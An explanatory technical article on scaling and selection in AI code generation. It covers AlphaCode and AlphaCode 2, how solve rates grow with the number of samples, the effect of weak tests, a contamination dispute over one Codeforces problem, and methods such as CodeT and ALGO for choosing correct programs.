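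The average improves slowly because of problems with a very small p, the chance that a single sample solves the problem. After 100 samples, a model has almost certainly solved any given problem with p above 1/20, so nearly all the remaining failures are on harder ones. Further improvement depends on how many problems have p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share left unsolved after k samples falls in proportion to 1/k^b for large k. They also proved that, under mild conditions, this power law appears only if the density has that shape near zero.

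If b = 1, the values of p are spread evenly near zero, and taking ten times as many samples cuts the number of unsolved problems to a tenth. If b = 0.1, many more problems are very hard, and taking ten times as many samples cuts the number of unsolved problems only to 79% of what it was.

As b approaches zero, the density approaches 1/p, which means log10 p is evenly spread. This distribution must have a smallest p, because otherwise the density would add up to infinity. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that when there is a smallest p, the remaining failures decline exponentially at very large k. The number of solved problems grows logarithmically only until k approaches one over the smallest p. AlphaCode was far from that point, with more than 60% of the problems still unsolved after a million samples.

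### When more samples stop being worthwhile

Because the solve rate grows logarithmically with the number of samples, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the solve rate. At AlphaCode's average rate of 5.0 points per tenfold increase in samples, going from 31.8% to 50% would take more than three further tenfold increases, or several billion samples per problem. Li and colleagues called this exponential growth prohibitive and pointed to better models as the solution, because a model whose solve rate rises faster with additional samples can reach the same solve rate with far fewer of them.

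Brown and colleagues' results also suggest that a better model helps more than extra samples on contest problems. They compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 at the same total computation, which allows the smaller model many more samples. The larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests, although the smaller one always did on three mathematics benchmarks.

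None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples. On MATH, however, repeated sampling raised the share of problems solved from 0.27% to 57% even for the 160-million-parameter version. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia was trained on too little code.

A language model gives every possible program some probability, so unlimited sampling would in principle solve every problem, but this is no help in practice because it could take far too many samples. For example, AlphaCode's vocabulary has 8,000 tokens, and a model that chose among them at random would write one particular 200-token program about once in 10^781 attempts.

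It is also hard to know whether more samples would solve an unsolved problem. If 10,000 samples all fail, p is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, but it could be one in 100,000 or one in 10^50. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to all the problems together, using the number of unsolved problems to estimate how many have very small p. On artificial data with a known power law, their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual curve fitting. The method still assumes a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution, so it cannot establish whether any particular problem is solvable.

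### Wrong programs that pass

Drawing more samples also produces more wrong programs that pass the available tests. Suppose that for some hard problem, one sample in 10,000 is correct and one in 1,000 is wrong but passes. About one passing program in eleven is then correct, whether the system draws 10,000 samples or ten million.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a system that keeps sampling until a program passes the tests and then returns that program. The system's accuracy can never exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. The paper measures this share on HumanEval, 164 short Python tasks that OpenAI introduced with Codex, and on MBPP, another set of simple tasks. It uses the original tests as the filter, then much larger sets of tests to check whether the programs that passed are correct.

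Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the filter (false positives). For several of these models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so the models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of samples.

The share of false positives also rose with the number of attempts, even though each sample is independent of the ones before it. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so programs that passed later were mostly for hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested.

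Contests are more forgiving because a system can submit several programs per problem. In the example with one correct program in eleven, a single random pick from a large pool of passing programs is correct 9% of the time, but at least one of ten picks is correct 61% of the time. The exact figures from short Python tasks are therefore a poor guide to contest results. The limit still applies to any system that relies only on the public tests, and to exceed it the system needs another way to tell the passing programs apart.

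False positives also inflate solve rates on research datasets with incomplete hidden tests. Under pass@k, each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass, so the measured solve rate can keep rising even when the true rate does not. A limit of ten submissions reduces this effect because at most ten programs are run against the hidden tests.

The audit of CodeContests by Li and colleagues covered only 50 accepted programs, so it gives a rough estimate of how often accepted programs are wrong or too slow. Two were wrong (4%), which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. Twenty-three were wrong or too slow (46%), which is compatible with a true rate of 32% to 61%.

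Tests in other datasets were less reliable. The researchers found that 60% of the programs they checked on APPS, an earlier set of programming problems, were wrong, as were 30% on HumanEval. They had drawn a million samples per problem for CodeContests but only 10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval. Fewer samples mean fewer chances to find a wrong program that passes the tests, so the comparison probably understates how much better the CodeContests tests were.

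Reducing AlphaCode's CodeContests solve rates by 46% would be a mistake, because the audit looked at only one accepted program per problem, and another program for the same problem may have been fast enough. The effect on the slope of the scaling curve is unknown, because Li and colleagues did not repeat the audit at different sample sizes. This issue does not affect AlphaCode's ranking on Codeforces, where the official judge used its own tests.

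### Better tests for contest problems

Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues took the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct and ran them against the dataset's own tests. Of the 122 problems in the test set with Python solutions, 35 had at least one listed solution that failed. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. Others have tests with invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem statement specifies a positive number. On such problems, a model may need extra samples to match the output that the tests accept.

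Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeContests+* that only 67.1% of the tests in CodeContests had valid inputs. Many of the invalid inputs come from the random changes that Li and colleagues made to existing tests. They checked that 30 correct solutions agreed on each input, but this did not catch every invalid one, because correct programs can agree on an input that the problem forbids.

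To replace them, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a program for each problem that generates inputs, including large ones and ones designed to expose likely mistakes. The model also wrote a validator to check each input against the limits in the problem statement. When an input failed, the model was told why and revised the generator. A known correct solution then supplied the expected outputs. The validators can miss a limit too, and the team acknowledged that a small number of invalid tests remained.

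Wang and colleagues compared the old and new tests on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts. For each problem, they measured the share of correct submissions the tests accepted and the share of incorrect submissions the tests rejected. With the same thresholds for both measures, about twice as many problems were usable with the new tests. The clearest improvement was in accepting correct programs. But an AI system may make different mistakes from human contestants, so tests that catch human errors may miss a model's.

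In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated their tests on programs written by a language model. They were particularly concerned with slow programs, which random inputs often fail to expose. In one of their examples, the task is to find the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program that follows the path from each node to the root is fast on a random tree, where the paths are short, but runs out of time when the tree is a single long chain.

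He and colleagues therefore asked a language model to describe flawed solutions to each problem, think of situations in which they would fail, and write programs that generate such inputs. They ran up to eight human solutions per problem to get the expected outputs, and kept the tests only if two of the solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The share of accepted programs that were actually correct was about 11 percentage points higher on average than with existing tests, and up to 40 points higher on harder problems. Systems also draw the most samples on harder problems, so poor tests distort measurements most there.

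Language models remain much weaker than human experts at writing such tests, according to *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025). The best model in one of its comparisons, Qwen3-32B, scored 43.8% overall at exposing faulty programs. It scored 52.2% on programs that give wrong answers but only 21.2% on those that exceed the time limit. Every other model in the comparison also did worse on slow programs than on wrong ones.

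Test quality also matters for training, because reinforcement learning rewards a wrong program if it passes the tests. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same problems, one with the old CodeContests tests and one with their own. The copy trained with the new tests performed clearly better.

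## What did AlphaCode 2 gain from a scoring model?

AlphaCode's pool of samples often contained a correct program that the system failed to submit. For AlphaCode 2, announced on 6 December 2023, Google DeepMind added a second language model that estimates how likely each surviving program is to be correct. It also replaced the model that writes the programs. Both new models are versions of Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model in the Gemini family that Google launched the same day.

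### From Gemini Pro to ten submissions

Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini Pro in two rounds using GOLD, the method that gives unlikely tokens less weight. The first round used an updated version of CodeContests with about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs, compared with roughly 12 million in AlphaCode's training data. The short second round used a different, higher-quality dataset. The team varied the training settings to produce a family of models, which together write a wider range of programs than one model would.

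The system draws up to a million samples per problem, divided evenly among the models. As in AlphaCode, each sample gets random tags and a random difficulty rating, but AlphaCode 2 also varies the temperature. It no longer writes Python, only C++, because the team found the C++ samples were better.

AlphaCode 2 discards samples that don't compile, which are fewer than 5% of the total, and samples that fail the public tests. Together, these filters remove about 95% of the samples and leave an average of 50,000 candidates per problem. With AlphaCode's largest model, only about 7,300 samples in a million passed the public tests, although on a different set of problems.

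The system clusters the remaining programs by their behaviour, as AlphaCode did, and keeps the ten largest clusters. The scoring model then gives each program in these clusters a score between 0 and 1 for its estimated correctness. The system submits the highest-scoring program from each cluster in turn, stopping when one is correct. The paper *Gemini* (2023) calls the scoring model a "reward model". Developers usually use a reward model's scores to train a language model, but AlphaCode 2 uses them to choose programs.

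### What the scoring model can change

The scoring model does not affect which clusters the system keeps. If the correct programs form the eleventh-largest cluster, the system discards them before scoring, even if they would have received the highest scores.

Within a cluster, the choice of program matters only if some members would pass the hidden tests and others would fail. When the generated tests expose every mistake, the programs in a cluster are either all correct or all incorrect, but the tests often miss something. For "Backspace", a program that tries every combination is too slow to pass the hidden tests, but it gives the same outputs as the fast solution on short strings, so both end up in one cluster. If 300 programs in the cluster are fast and 700 are slow, a random pick succeeds 30% of the time. A scoring model that gave the slow programs lower scores could bring this close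 to 100%.

The scoring model can help most where the generated tests are weak. It also has to pick a program from every cluster, even those with only wrong programs. On a problem with one right answer per input, most of the ten clusters will usually be wrong, so a long run of rejected submissions does not mean that the model scores badly.

Google DeepMind did not say whether the system submits its ten picks in order of score or of cluster size. The order cannot change the share of problems solved, because the system may submit all ten, but it affects the penalty for wrong attempts.

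### Twelve contests

The team evaluated the system on 77 problems from 12 past Codeforces contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems and AlphaCode solved 25%, which corresponds to 33 and 19 problems. With only 77 problems, the 95% confidence interval for AlphaCode 2's solve rate runs from about 32% to 54%, and this doesn't account for how representative the contests were.

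The team estimated that AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of participants, compared with 46% for AlphaCode (50% according to *Gemini*). In its two best contests, AlphaCode 2 outperformed more than 99.5% of participants.

Li and colleagues ranked the original AlphaCode in each contest and averaged the ranks. The AlphaCode 2 team averaged scores instead. They divided every human score by the best human score in the same contest and plotted the average of these normalized scores against the contestants' ranking. Then they calculated AlphaCode 2's average normalized score and found where it fell on the human curve. They included a time penalty, assuming that the system would take the problems from easiest to hardest and finish sampling for the last one after two hours.

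Averaging scores before looking up the percentile can give a higher result than averaging percentiles. Suppose a contestant with 20% of the best score is ahead of half the field, one with 40% is ahead of 85%, and one with 60% is ahead of 95%. A system that scores 20% in one contest and 60% in another has an average score of 40%, which puts it at the 85th percentile, but the average of its two percentiles is 72.5. This happens because a few contestants score far above everyone else, so near the top a large increase in score adds few percentile points. AlphaCode 2's results were uneven, which may have raised its estimate, but the team did not publish the system's rank in each contest.

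The day after the launch, a Codeforces user, Chilli, published a reconstruction of the evaluation. AlphaCode 2 had submitted its programs from accounts with recognisable names, and Chilli followed one full run through 11 of the 12 contests. This run also solved 43% of the problems. Its results implied a rating of about 1630, some 400 points above AlphaCode's. Google DeepMind had placed the system between the Codeforces ranks "Expert" and "Candidate Master", which meet at 1900, well above the reconstructed rating. A rating of 1630 would still put the system ahead of roughly 85% to 90% of the site's users, which agrees with the published percentile.

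Chilli found that 11 of the 12 contests were division 2 rounds, which are meant for less experienced contestants, and the other was a combined round with the harder division. The 85% therefore mostly compares AlphaCode 2 with contestants in division 2 rounds. Halfway through one of the contests, the organisers announced that it would not count towards ratings, and Chilli expected that many people then stopped trying.

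Chilli also found the choice of contests odd. The team ran its evaluations in October and November, but the most recent contest was from June, and the team skipped at least one round between two that it included. The accounts had submitted to the same 12 contests repeatedly, which gave the team a chance to tune the system to them. But picking the luckiest run could not have added much. Chilli found only two problems that AlphaCode 2 had solved in other runs but not in the reconstructed one.

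The system's speed also improved its rank. In one contest its result corresponded to a rating of 2196, although everyone down to a rating of about 1640 had solved the same problems. It solved few hard problems. The only ones rated above 1600 were a famous exception rated 3200 and four others rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700.

One problem rated only 1200 went unsolved in every run, despite many attempts. Chilli guessed that the problem's public tests were too uninformative for the filter to work well. If so, the scoring model did not make up for the weak filter, though nobody outside the team can tell whether the pool contained a correct program.

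### Better programs or better choices?

Google DeepMind published no results for AlphaCode 2 without the scoring model, such as from a run that picked a program at random from each of the same ten clusters, so the gain from reranking alone is unknown. The increase from 25% to 43% combines the effects of a new base model, new training data, a family of models instead of one or two, the switch to C++ and the scoring model. The team wrote that Gemini Pro had significantly improved both the writing and the scoring of programs, but gave no figure for either.

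AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million. If 95% of 100 samples fail the filter, about five remain, and the system can submit them all. On easy problems, more samples may survive than the ten it can submit, but a larger share of them is likely to be correct. Scoring the candidates therefore makes very little difference at this sample size, so the ten-thousandfold reduction in samples probably comes almost entirely from a model that writes better programs.

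Going from 100 samples to a million raised AlphaCode 2's solve rate by about 18 percentage points, or 4.5 for each tenfold increase. Selection must have mattered at that scale, because the system had to choose ten programs from about 50,000. But AlphaCode's largest model, with clustering and no scoring model, gained 4.4 points per tenfold increase between 1,000 and a million samples on its own validation set. The similar gains give no sign that scoring added much, but they don't rule it out, because the problems differ and no one knows how much AlphaCode 2 would have gained from more samples if it had picked programs at random.

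The team did not publish pass@k for the candidate pool either, so outsiders cannot tell how much a better choice of candidates could still have improved the results.

### The cost, and help from people

AlphaCode 2 needed fewer samples only to match AlphaCode's performance. It still sampled a million programs per problem to reach 43%, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that the system needed a lot of trial and error and was "too costly to operate at scale". The team also said it relied heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad programs.

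In another version of the system, human programmers added filters by specifying properties that a correct program must have. For "Backspace", a person might require the answer NO whenever t is longer than s, because a typist can't produce more letters than there are in s. A computer can check this on any generated input without having a full solution. With this help, the system's estimated rank rose above the 90th percentile.

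The improvement suggests that the system had still been failing to select some correct programs because its filter was too weak. Someone who can state a very informative property may already have solved part of the problem, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement to credit to the system when the team did not describe which properties people added or how long they spent on each problem.

### The dispute over "The Maximum Prefix"

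Google's launch video showed AlphaCode 2 solving the problem rated 3200. It is problem G of CodeTON Round 4, a Codeforces contest scheduled for 31 March 2023, eight months before the launch. By December, the organisers' editorial explaining the solution and many people's programs were online. If any of this was in the training data, the model might have remembered the answer. In the video, Rémi Leblond, who led the project, said the system had never seen the problems it solved.

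The problem concerns a list of random numbers, where the i-th number is 1 with probability p_i and −1 otherwise. S is the highest running total, counting the initial 0. The list is worth h_S points, where the values of h are given. A program must print the expected number of points for every list length up to n, which can be as large as 5,000.

A short solution uses dynamic programming, which builds up a table of answers to smaller problems. Let g(i, x) be the expected number of points when the first i numbers are still unknown and the highest running total of the rest, counted from its own start, is x. Then g(0, x) = h_x, and

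g(i, x) = p_i · g(i − 1, x + 1) + (1 − p_i) · g(i − 1, max(x − 1, 0)).

The first term covers the case where the i-th number is 1, and the second covers the case where it is −1. The answer for length k is g(k, 0). The hard part is thinking to work backwards. The program itself needs only two nested loops and a table of about 12.5 million entries.

Codeforces users soon noticed that several of AlphaCode 2's accepted programs closely resembled the editorial. One pointed to matching variable names and formatting, and another found that programs people had written during the contest had quite different loops. The results also looked suspicious because, in the same contest, the system made six wrong attempts before solving the second problem and failed on three others that were easier than G.

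Leblond replied that the fine-tuning data ended well before the contest. The team had also searched the pre-training data for the problem, its solutions and its editorial and found nothing, and the pre-trained model could not solve the problem. Even after fine-tuning, very few raw samples were correct. The success rate was several orders of magnitude lower than on training problems, nearly all of which the system solved.

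He also explained that the visible programs looked so much alike because the team had been debugging on the public site, and every program the critics saw came from the same cluster as the first correct one. Filtering, clustering and reranking had discarded a great many wrong programs before the apparent success at the first attempt. He thought the problem's public test was unusually thorough, so a program could hardly pass it without solving the problem.

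The low success rate is good evidence that the model had not learned this problem the way it learned its training problems. It is weaker evidence against a slight leak in the pre-training data, because with enough samples even a slight leak can lead to a solution. If leaked text raised the chance of success to only one in 100,000, a million samples would still contain about ten correct programs. The pre-trained model's failure to solve the problem is also evidence against a slight leak, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts, which Leblond did not give.

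His explanation, that the programs were selected from one cluster, accounts for why AlphaCode 2's programs resembled each other, but not why they resembled the editorial. As one user pointed out, the solution's shortness partly explains the resemblance to the editorial, since there are few ways to write two loops around the same formula. The matching variable names are harder to explain, though a match between common names is weak evidence.

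Leakage through fine-tuning therefore seems unlikely, but leakage through pre-training remains possible. Outsiders could not repeat the team's searches because Google DeepMind had not released the data or the model. Many critics asked for the system to compete in live contests, where no solutions exist yet. That would have tested the system on new problems, but it could not have shown how the system solved this one.

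Without its solution to problem G, AlphaCode 2 would have solved 32 of 77 problems, or 42%. Its percentile could fall more, because a problem this hard is worth many points. A confirmed leak would matter mainly because it would cast doubt on the results for the other problems, which came from the same months and relied on the same checks.

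## How can a correct program be recognised without the hidden tests?

Google DeepMind did not report how much AlphaCode 2 gained from its scoring model, but other researchers have measured the effect of selection separately. They apply several selection rules to the same pool of candidates and compare how many problems they solve with each rule, so any difference comes from the rule. Most of these experiments allow only one submission per problem, which makes selection harder than in a contest that allows ten or fifty.

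### Agreement between programs

AlphaCode submitted programs from its largest behavioural clusters first. This works when correct programs produce matching outputs more often than wrong ones do. Suppose 20% of the candidates that pass the public tests are correct and form one cluster, while the wrong ones split into forty clusters of 2% each. The largest cluster is the correct one, so a single submission solves the problem, whereas a random pick would succeed only 20% of the time.

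Wrong programs can agree too, for example because the model often misreads the problem statement in the same way. If one shared misreading accounts for 30% of the candidates and the correct programs form the next largest cluster, a system that submits from the largest cluster first will fail if it has one submission. With ten, it succeeds on its second attempt. Drawing more candidates doesn't change the order, because the shares stay the same and a larger pool only makes it less likely that chance will put the correct cluster first.

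Choosing programs from the largest clusters can be slightly worse than choosing at random. If only 0.1% of the candidates are correct and the wrong ones form forty clusters of about 2.5% each, the correct cluster is the smallest of the forty-one. Ten random picks would include a correct program about 1% of the time, but the ten largest clusters would contain none.

There is a simple condition under which cluster size is certain to work. Let q be the share of candidates in the correct cluster. Each wrong cluster of at least the same size also takes up a share of q or more, and all the wrong programs together make up 1 − q, so there can be at most (1 − q)/q such clusters. With n submissions, the system therefore always reaches the correct cluster if

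q > 1/(n + 1).

The threshold is 50% for one submission, about 9% for ten and about 2% for fifty, the limit at the IOI. Below the threshold, success depends on how much the wrong programs differ from one another.

This condition assumes that all correct programs give the same outputs, which is false for problems with several right answers. "Gregor and Cryptography", for example, asks for two numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. For P = 7, a program that searches might print 2 and 3, while one that uses the shortcut of printing 2 and P − 1 prints 2 and 6. Both answers are right, but the programs end up in different clusters.

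Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, tested a majority vote on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. They drew 16 candidate programs for each of 511 problems, clustered them by their outputs on generated inputs, and picked one at random from the largest cluster. The share of problems solved by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 40.9% with a single attempt to 46.6%. For o1-mini, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, it rose from 76.5% to 81.6%. The weakest model went from 1.2% to 2.5%. One would expect a small gain there, because a model that rarely writes a correct program will seldom write enough of them to form the largest cluster.

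The inputs for clustering need no known outputs, so they can be produced with little computation. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) presents DiffCodeGen, which uses fuzzing, in which an ordinary program generates many inputs without calling a language model. With 18 candidates per problem and no public tests, DiffCodeGen matched or outperformed a majority vote based on tests that a language model had written.

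Contest inputs often have to satisfy conditions that automatic changes break, but the model can help produce valid inputs. At IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues entered a system under the contestants' time limits and submission rules. To rank its large final pool of candidates, the system had the model write 50 input generators for each problem and validators to check their output. It ran the generators until it had 100 valid inputs, then ran every successfully compiled candidate on all 100.

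Choosing a program by agreement fails when the most common behaviour is wrong. The risk is greater when agreement is also used as a reward, as in some methods that keep training the model while it works on a problem. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) warns that such updates can strengthen a wrong consensus and carry the error over to other problems.

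### Agreement between programs and tests

A language model can also write complete tests, each with an input and an expected output, but some of the expected outputs will be wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) at Microsoft developed *CodeT*, which deals with this by looking for programs and tests that support each other.

The same model writes the programs and the tests. To obtain tests, CodeT shows the model an empty function with a comment about checking its correctness, followed by the start of a Python "assert" statement. On HumanEval, it samples 100 continuations and keeps up to five valid tests from each. It then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is

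f(S) = |S_x| · |S_y|,

where |S_x| is the number of programs in the group and |S_y| is the number of tests they pass. CodeT submits a program from the group with the highest score, or one from each of the top k groups if it may submit k.

Suppose a model has written four programs and four tests for "Backspace". The last test is wrong because a typist can't get "b" from "abc". Pressing Backspace in place of "c" deletes the "b".

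| Programs | abc → c: YES | abc → a: YES | ab → ba: NO | abc → b: YES (wrong) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs | pass | pass | pass | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| One that checks whether s ends in t | pass | fail | pass | fail | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| One that checks whether the letters of t appear in s in order | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Counting passed tests alone would favour the last program, which rests on the same misunderstanding as the wrong test. CodeT chooses a correct program because two programs behave correctly. But if the model had written the last program twice, its group would have scored 8 (2 programs × 4 passed tests), and CodeT would have chosen a program from it instead.

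In practice, CodeT uses the square root of |S_x|, so that a large group of programs that pass few tests does not outrank a small group that passes many. In the table, the correct group still ranks first, but only by 4.24 to 4.

On HumanEval, OpenAI's strongest Codex model solved 47.0% of the tasks with a single program. With 100 candidates, choosing from the largest cluster solved 55.1%, and CodeT solved 65.8%. Both parts of CodeT's score, the number of tests and the number of programs, mattered. With a weaker Codex model, ranking by the number of tests alone solved 29.9%, less than the 33.5% it solved with a single program. Ranking by the number of programs alone solved 41.2%, and combining the two solved 44.5%.

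The quality of the tests also mattered. CodeGen, an openly available model, solved 36.7% of the tasks when CodeT used CodeGen's own tests and 47.7% when it used tests from the strongest Codex model. The candidate programs were no better in the second case, so CodeGen's tests had kept CodeT from finding many correct programs.

CodeT assumes that incorrect programs rarely behave alike and that the model draws programs and tests independently. A misreading of the task that recurs across the model's programs and tests violates both assumptions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that, on 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, the weaker Codex model had written a correct program that was not in the top-ranked group. They attributed about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the task.

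In another case, the problem statement was ambiguous. The task was to sort a list in an order that depended on "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs summed the whole list and passed 138 tests, while three correctly summed only the first and last values and passed 158. Multiplying the tests passed by the square root of the number of programs gave scores of 276 and about 274, so the wrong group ranked first.

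The gains were much smaller on contest problems. In an experiment that did not use the example tests, with 1,000 candidates for each CodeContests problem, a random pick solved 0.7% of the problems and CodeT solved 2.1%. In another experiment, the researchers added an example to the prompt and discarded every candidate that failed the example tests. From the remaining programs, a random pick solved 9.9% of the problems and CodeT's choice solved 9.6%.

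The examples in the problem statement were therefore far more useful than the tests the model wrote. Perfect selection would have solved 15.2%, so CodeT had room to improve on the random pick. With ten submissions it had hardly any room, because random picks already solved 14.5%, while CodeT solved 13.7%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues inspected the results by hand and blamed the poor quality of the generated tests.

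More recent work trains models specifically to write tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler selection rule than CodeT. The model writes M tests for each of N candidates, every candidate runs on all N × M tests, and the method selects the candidate that passes the most. According to the paper, this helps only if enough of the expected outputs are right and the tests separate good candidates from bad ones.

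An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose 70 of 100 tests have the right output. A correct program passes those 70. A faulty program that fails seven of them passes the other 63, so the correct program ranks higher. But if the faulty program also passes eight of the 30 wrong tests, because those tests share its mistake, it passes 71 in total and ranks above the correct program.

A model that is given the candidate program can write tests that target likely mistakes in it, but it may also copy a mistake from the program into a test's expected output. *Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write programs and another to write tests, and avoids this copying during selection by giving the test writer only the problem statement. The test writer produces 16 sets of tests, and the system runs all 16 candidates on every set. The two models can still misinterpret the statement in the same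 way.

Writing tests also takes computation. For a comparison with CodeT, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allowed up to 500 generated tests per task on an extended version of HumanEval, but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where tests took much more computation to generate because the problems were longer.

### A slow program as the reference

A program that tries every possibility is often easy to write even when a fast one is hard to find. On small inputs, it can supply the expected outputs, which models predict poorly. Human contestants check their own solutions this way, and ALGO automates the technique.

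In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) first measured how much harder it is for ChatGPT to write an efficient solution than a brute-force one. They asked it for an efficient solution and, separately, for the most straightforward one, ignoring the time limit. On CodeContests, 7.9% of the efficient solutions were correct, compared with 72.0% of the brute-force ones. The tests had no time limit, so a solution meant to be efficient still counted as correct if it was slow. On HumanEval, where tasks seldom need a clever algorithm, the two rates were nearly equal.

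ALGO prompts the model for a brute-force program, repeating until one passes the public tests. The model also writes a program that generates random inputs, with no variable longer than ten. ALGO then compares each fast candidate's outputs on these inputs with those of the brute-force program. For "Backspace", a string of ten letters allows only 1,024 combinations of typing a letter and pressing Backspace, so the brute-force program finishes almost at once.

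Zhang and colleagues reused the 1,000 Codex programs per problem from the CodeT experiment without examples, so the results are directly comparable:

| Selection rule | 1 submission | 10 submissions | 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.7% | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| CodeT | 2.1% | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| ALGO | 5.6% | 7.7% | 11.1% |

ALGO's advantage over CodeT is largest with one submission and shrinks as more are allowed, because it then matters less which program is submitted first. Some of the advantage may come from a better model, because a version of ChatGPT wrote ALGO's brute-force programs, whereas Codex wrote CodeT's tests.

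Another experiment removes this difference. ChatGPT wrote 20 candidates per problem, and the researchers used different sets of tests to choose among them. With a single submission, the solve rate was 4.4% using the public tests, 6.8% using tests ChatGPT had written directly, and 12.0% using ALGO's tests. This is better evidence that running a slow program gives more reliable outputs than asking a model to predict them.

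A wrong reference program in ALGO can do more damage than a wrong test in CodeT, because it can affect every test for the problem. If the brute-force program gives wrong answers on the generated inputs, ALGO rejects the correct candidates. About 28% of the brute-force programs for CodeContests were wrong even though they had passed the public tests. Problems with several right answers cause false rejections in ALGO too.

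Because the test inputs are short, ALGO also accepts candidates that give the right outputs but are too slow, and adding more short tests cannot fix this. In the researchers' experiments, using more than about 30 tests per problem helped very little.

### Models that judge the code

A model that reads the code might detect that a program is too slow even when it gives the right outputs on short inputs. Inala, Wang and colleagues trained such a model in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022) to estimate whether a program is correct without running it. AlphaCode 2's scoring model later estimated the correctness of programs within clusters.

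To make the training data, the researchers drew 100 programs for each training problem from a code-writing model and ran them on tests. Besides recording whether a program was correct, the labels could give the type of error if it crashed or ran out of time, or describe how a wrong answer differed from the right one, such as a list of the wrong length. The ranker, a fine-tuned version of a small model called CodeBERT, learned to predict these labels from the problem statement and the program. It then ranked new programs by the probability it gave to the label "correct".

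Inala and colleagues tested the ranker on validation problems from APPS for which at least one of 100 Codex programs was correct. On these, it raised Codex's solve rate with one submission from 26% to 39.6%. On the ordinary test set, the rate rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%. Codex had written a correct program for about 24% of the test problems, but for most of those the ranker chose an incorrect one.

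Part of the validation gain probably came from avoiding crashes. The share of chosen programs that ran without an error rose from 69.7% to 87.0%. This is useful in the setting the researchers had in mind, an editor where running unfinished code is difficult or unsafe. In a contest, a system can catch many of the same errors by running the programs, so the ranker would add less.

Developers still use this approach with larger models. *CodeScaler* (2026), for instance, trains a scoring model that can reward programs during reinforcement learning and choose the highest-scoring candidate afterwards.

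A model that scores candidates one at a time can be inconsistent. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) give an example from mathematics in which a model assigned a score of 0.0006 to one correct solution and 0.9999 to another that used almost the same steps. They therefore trained a model to examine two solutions together, write out its reasoning, and label each one correct or incorrect.

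PairJudge RM uses these judgments in a knockout tournament. It matches solutions with different final answers to avoid wasting comparisons on solutions that agree. If the model labels only one solution correct, that solution advances. If it labels both correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, both drop out.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, with 16, 32 or 64 candidate solutions from each of three models. On 500 problems from MATH, the tournament's average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 69.4% for a majority vote and 66.3% for the best conventional scoring model. On a harder set of olympiad problems, the tournament scored 33.9% and the majority vote 32.8%. The conventional scoring models did worse than the majority vote on both sets.

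It is unclear how well this carries over to programs. If a mathematical problem has one answer, solutions with different final answers cannot both be right, and the system can detect the difference immediately. With two programs, the system first has to run them on an input on which their outputs differ.

A knockout tournament needs only n − 1 comparisons for n candidates, but one mistake can eliminate the only correct candidate. Suppose the judging model picks the correct candidate in 80% of its matches. In a field of 16, a lone correct candidate has to win four matches, which happens with probability 0.8^4, or 41%. In a field of 1,024, it has to win ten, and the probability falls to 11%.

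*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) acknowledges that a knockout can eliminate a strong candidate early, but reports that this rarely happened in its experiments. Several checks compare each pair on different aspects, and the majority decides the match. Having several correct candidates also lowers the risk, since one can still win after another has lost. The method is therefore most vulnerable on the hardest problems, where correct candidates are rare.

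A model can also compare more than two candidates at once. *GenSelect* (2025) gives a reasoning model a set of solutions and asks it to choose the best. It shows the model a summary of each solution, because including the full reasoning gave no significant benefit in early experiments. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train small models to do this. The training is relatively simple because the researchers can check every candidate in advance and reward the model for picking a correct one. If the model instead combined several candidates into a new solution, the researchers would have to check each new solution during training.

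### An input that separates two programs

A judging model that only reads two programs has to predict what they would do. S\*, the system by Li, Cao and colleagues, runs them and has the model judge the results.

S\* starts with 16 candidates and has the model repair each one in up to two rounds, using that candidate's results on the public tests. It clusters the repaired programs by their outputs on generated inputs. For every pair of clusters, it takes one program from each and asks a model to write inputs on which the two will behave differently. It runs both programs on these inputs and shows the model the outputs. The model picks one of the programs, and that program's cluster gets a point. S\* submits a random program from the cluster with the most points.

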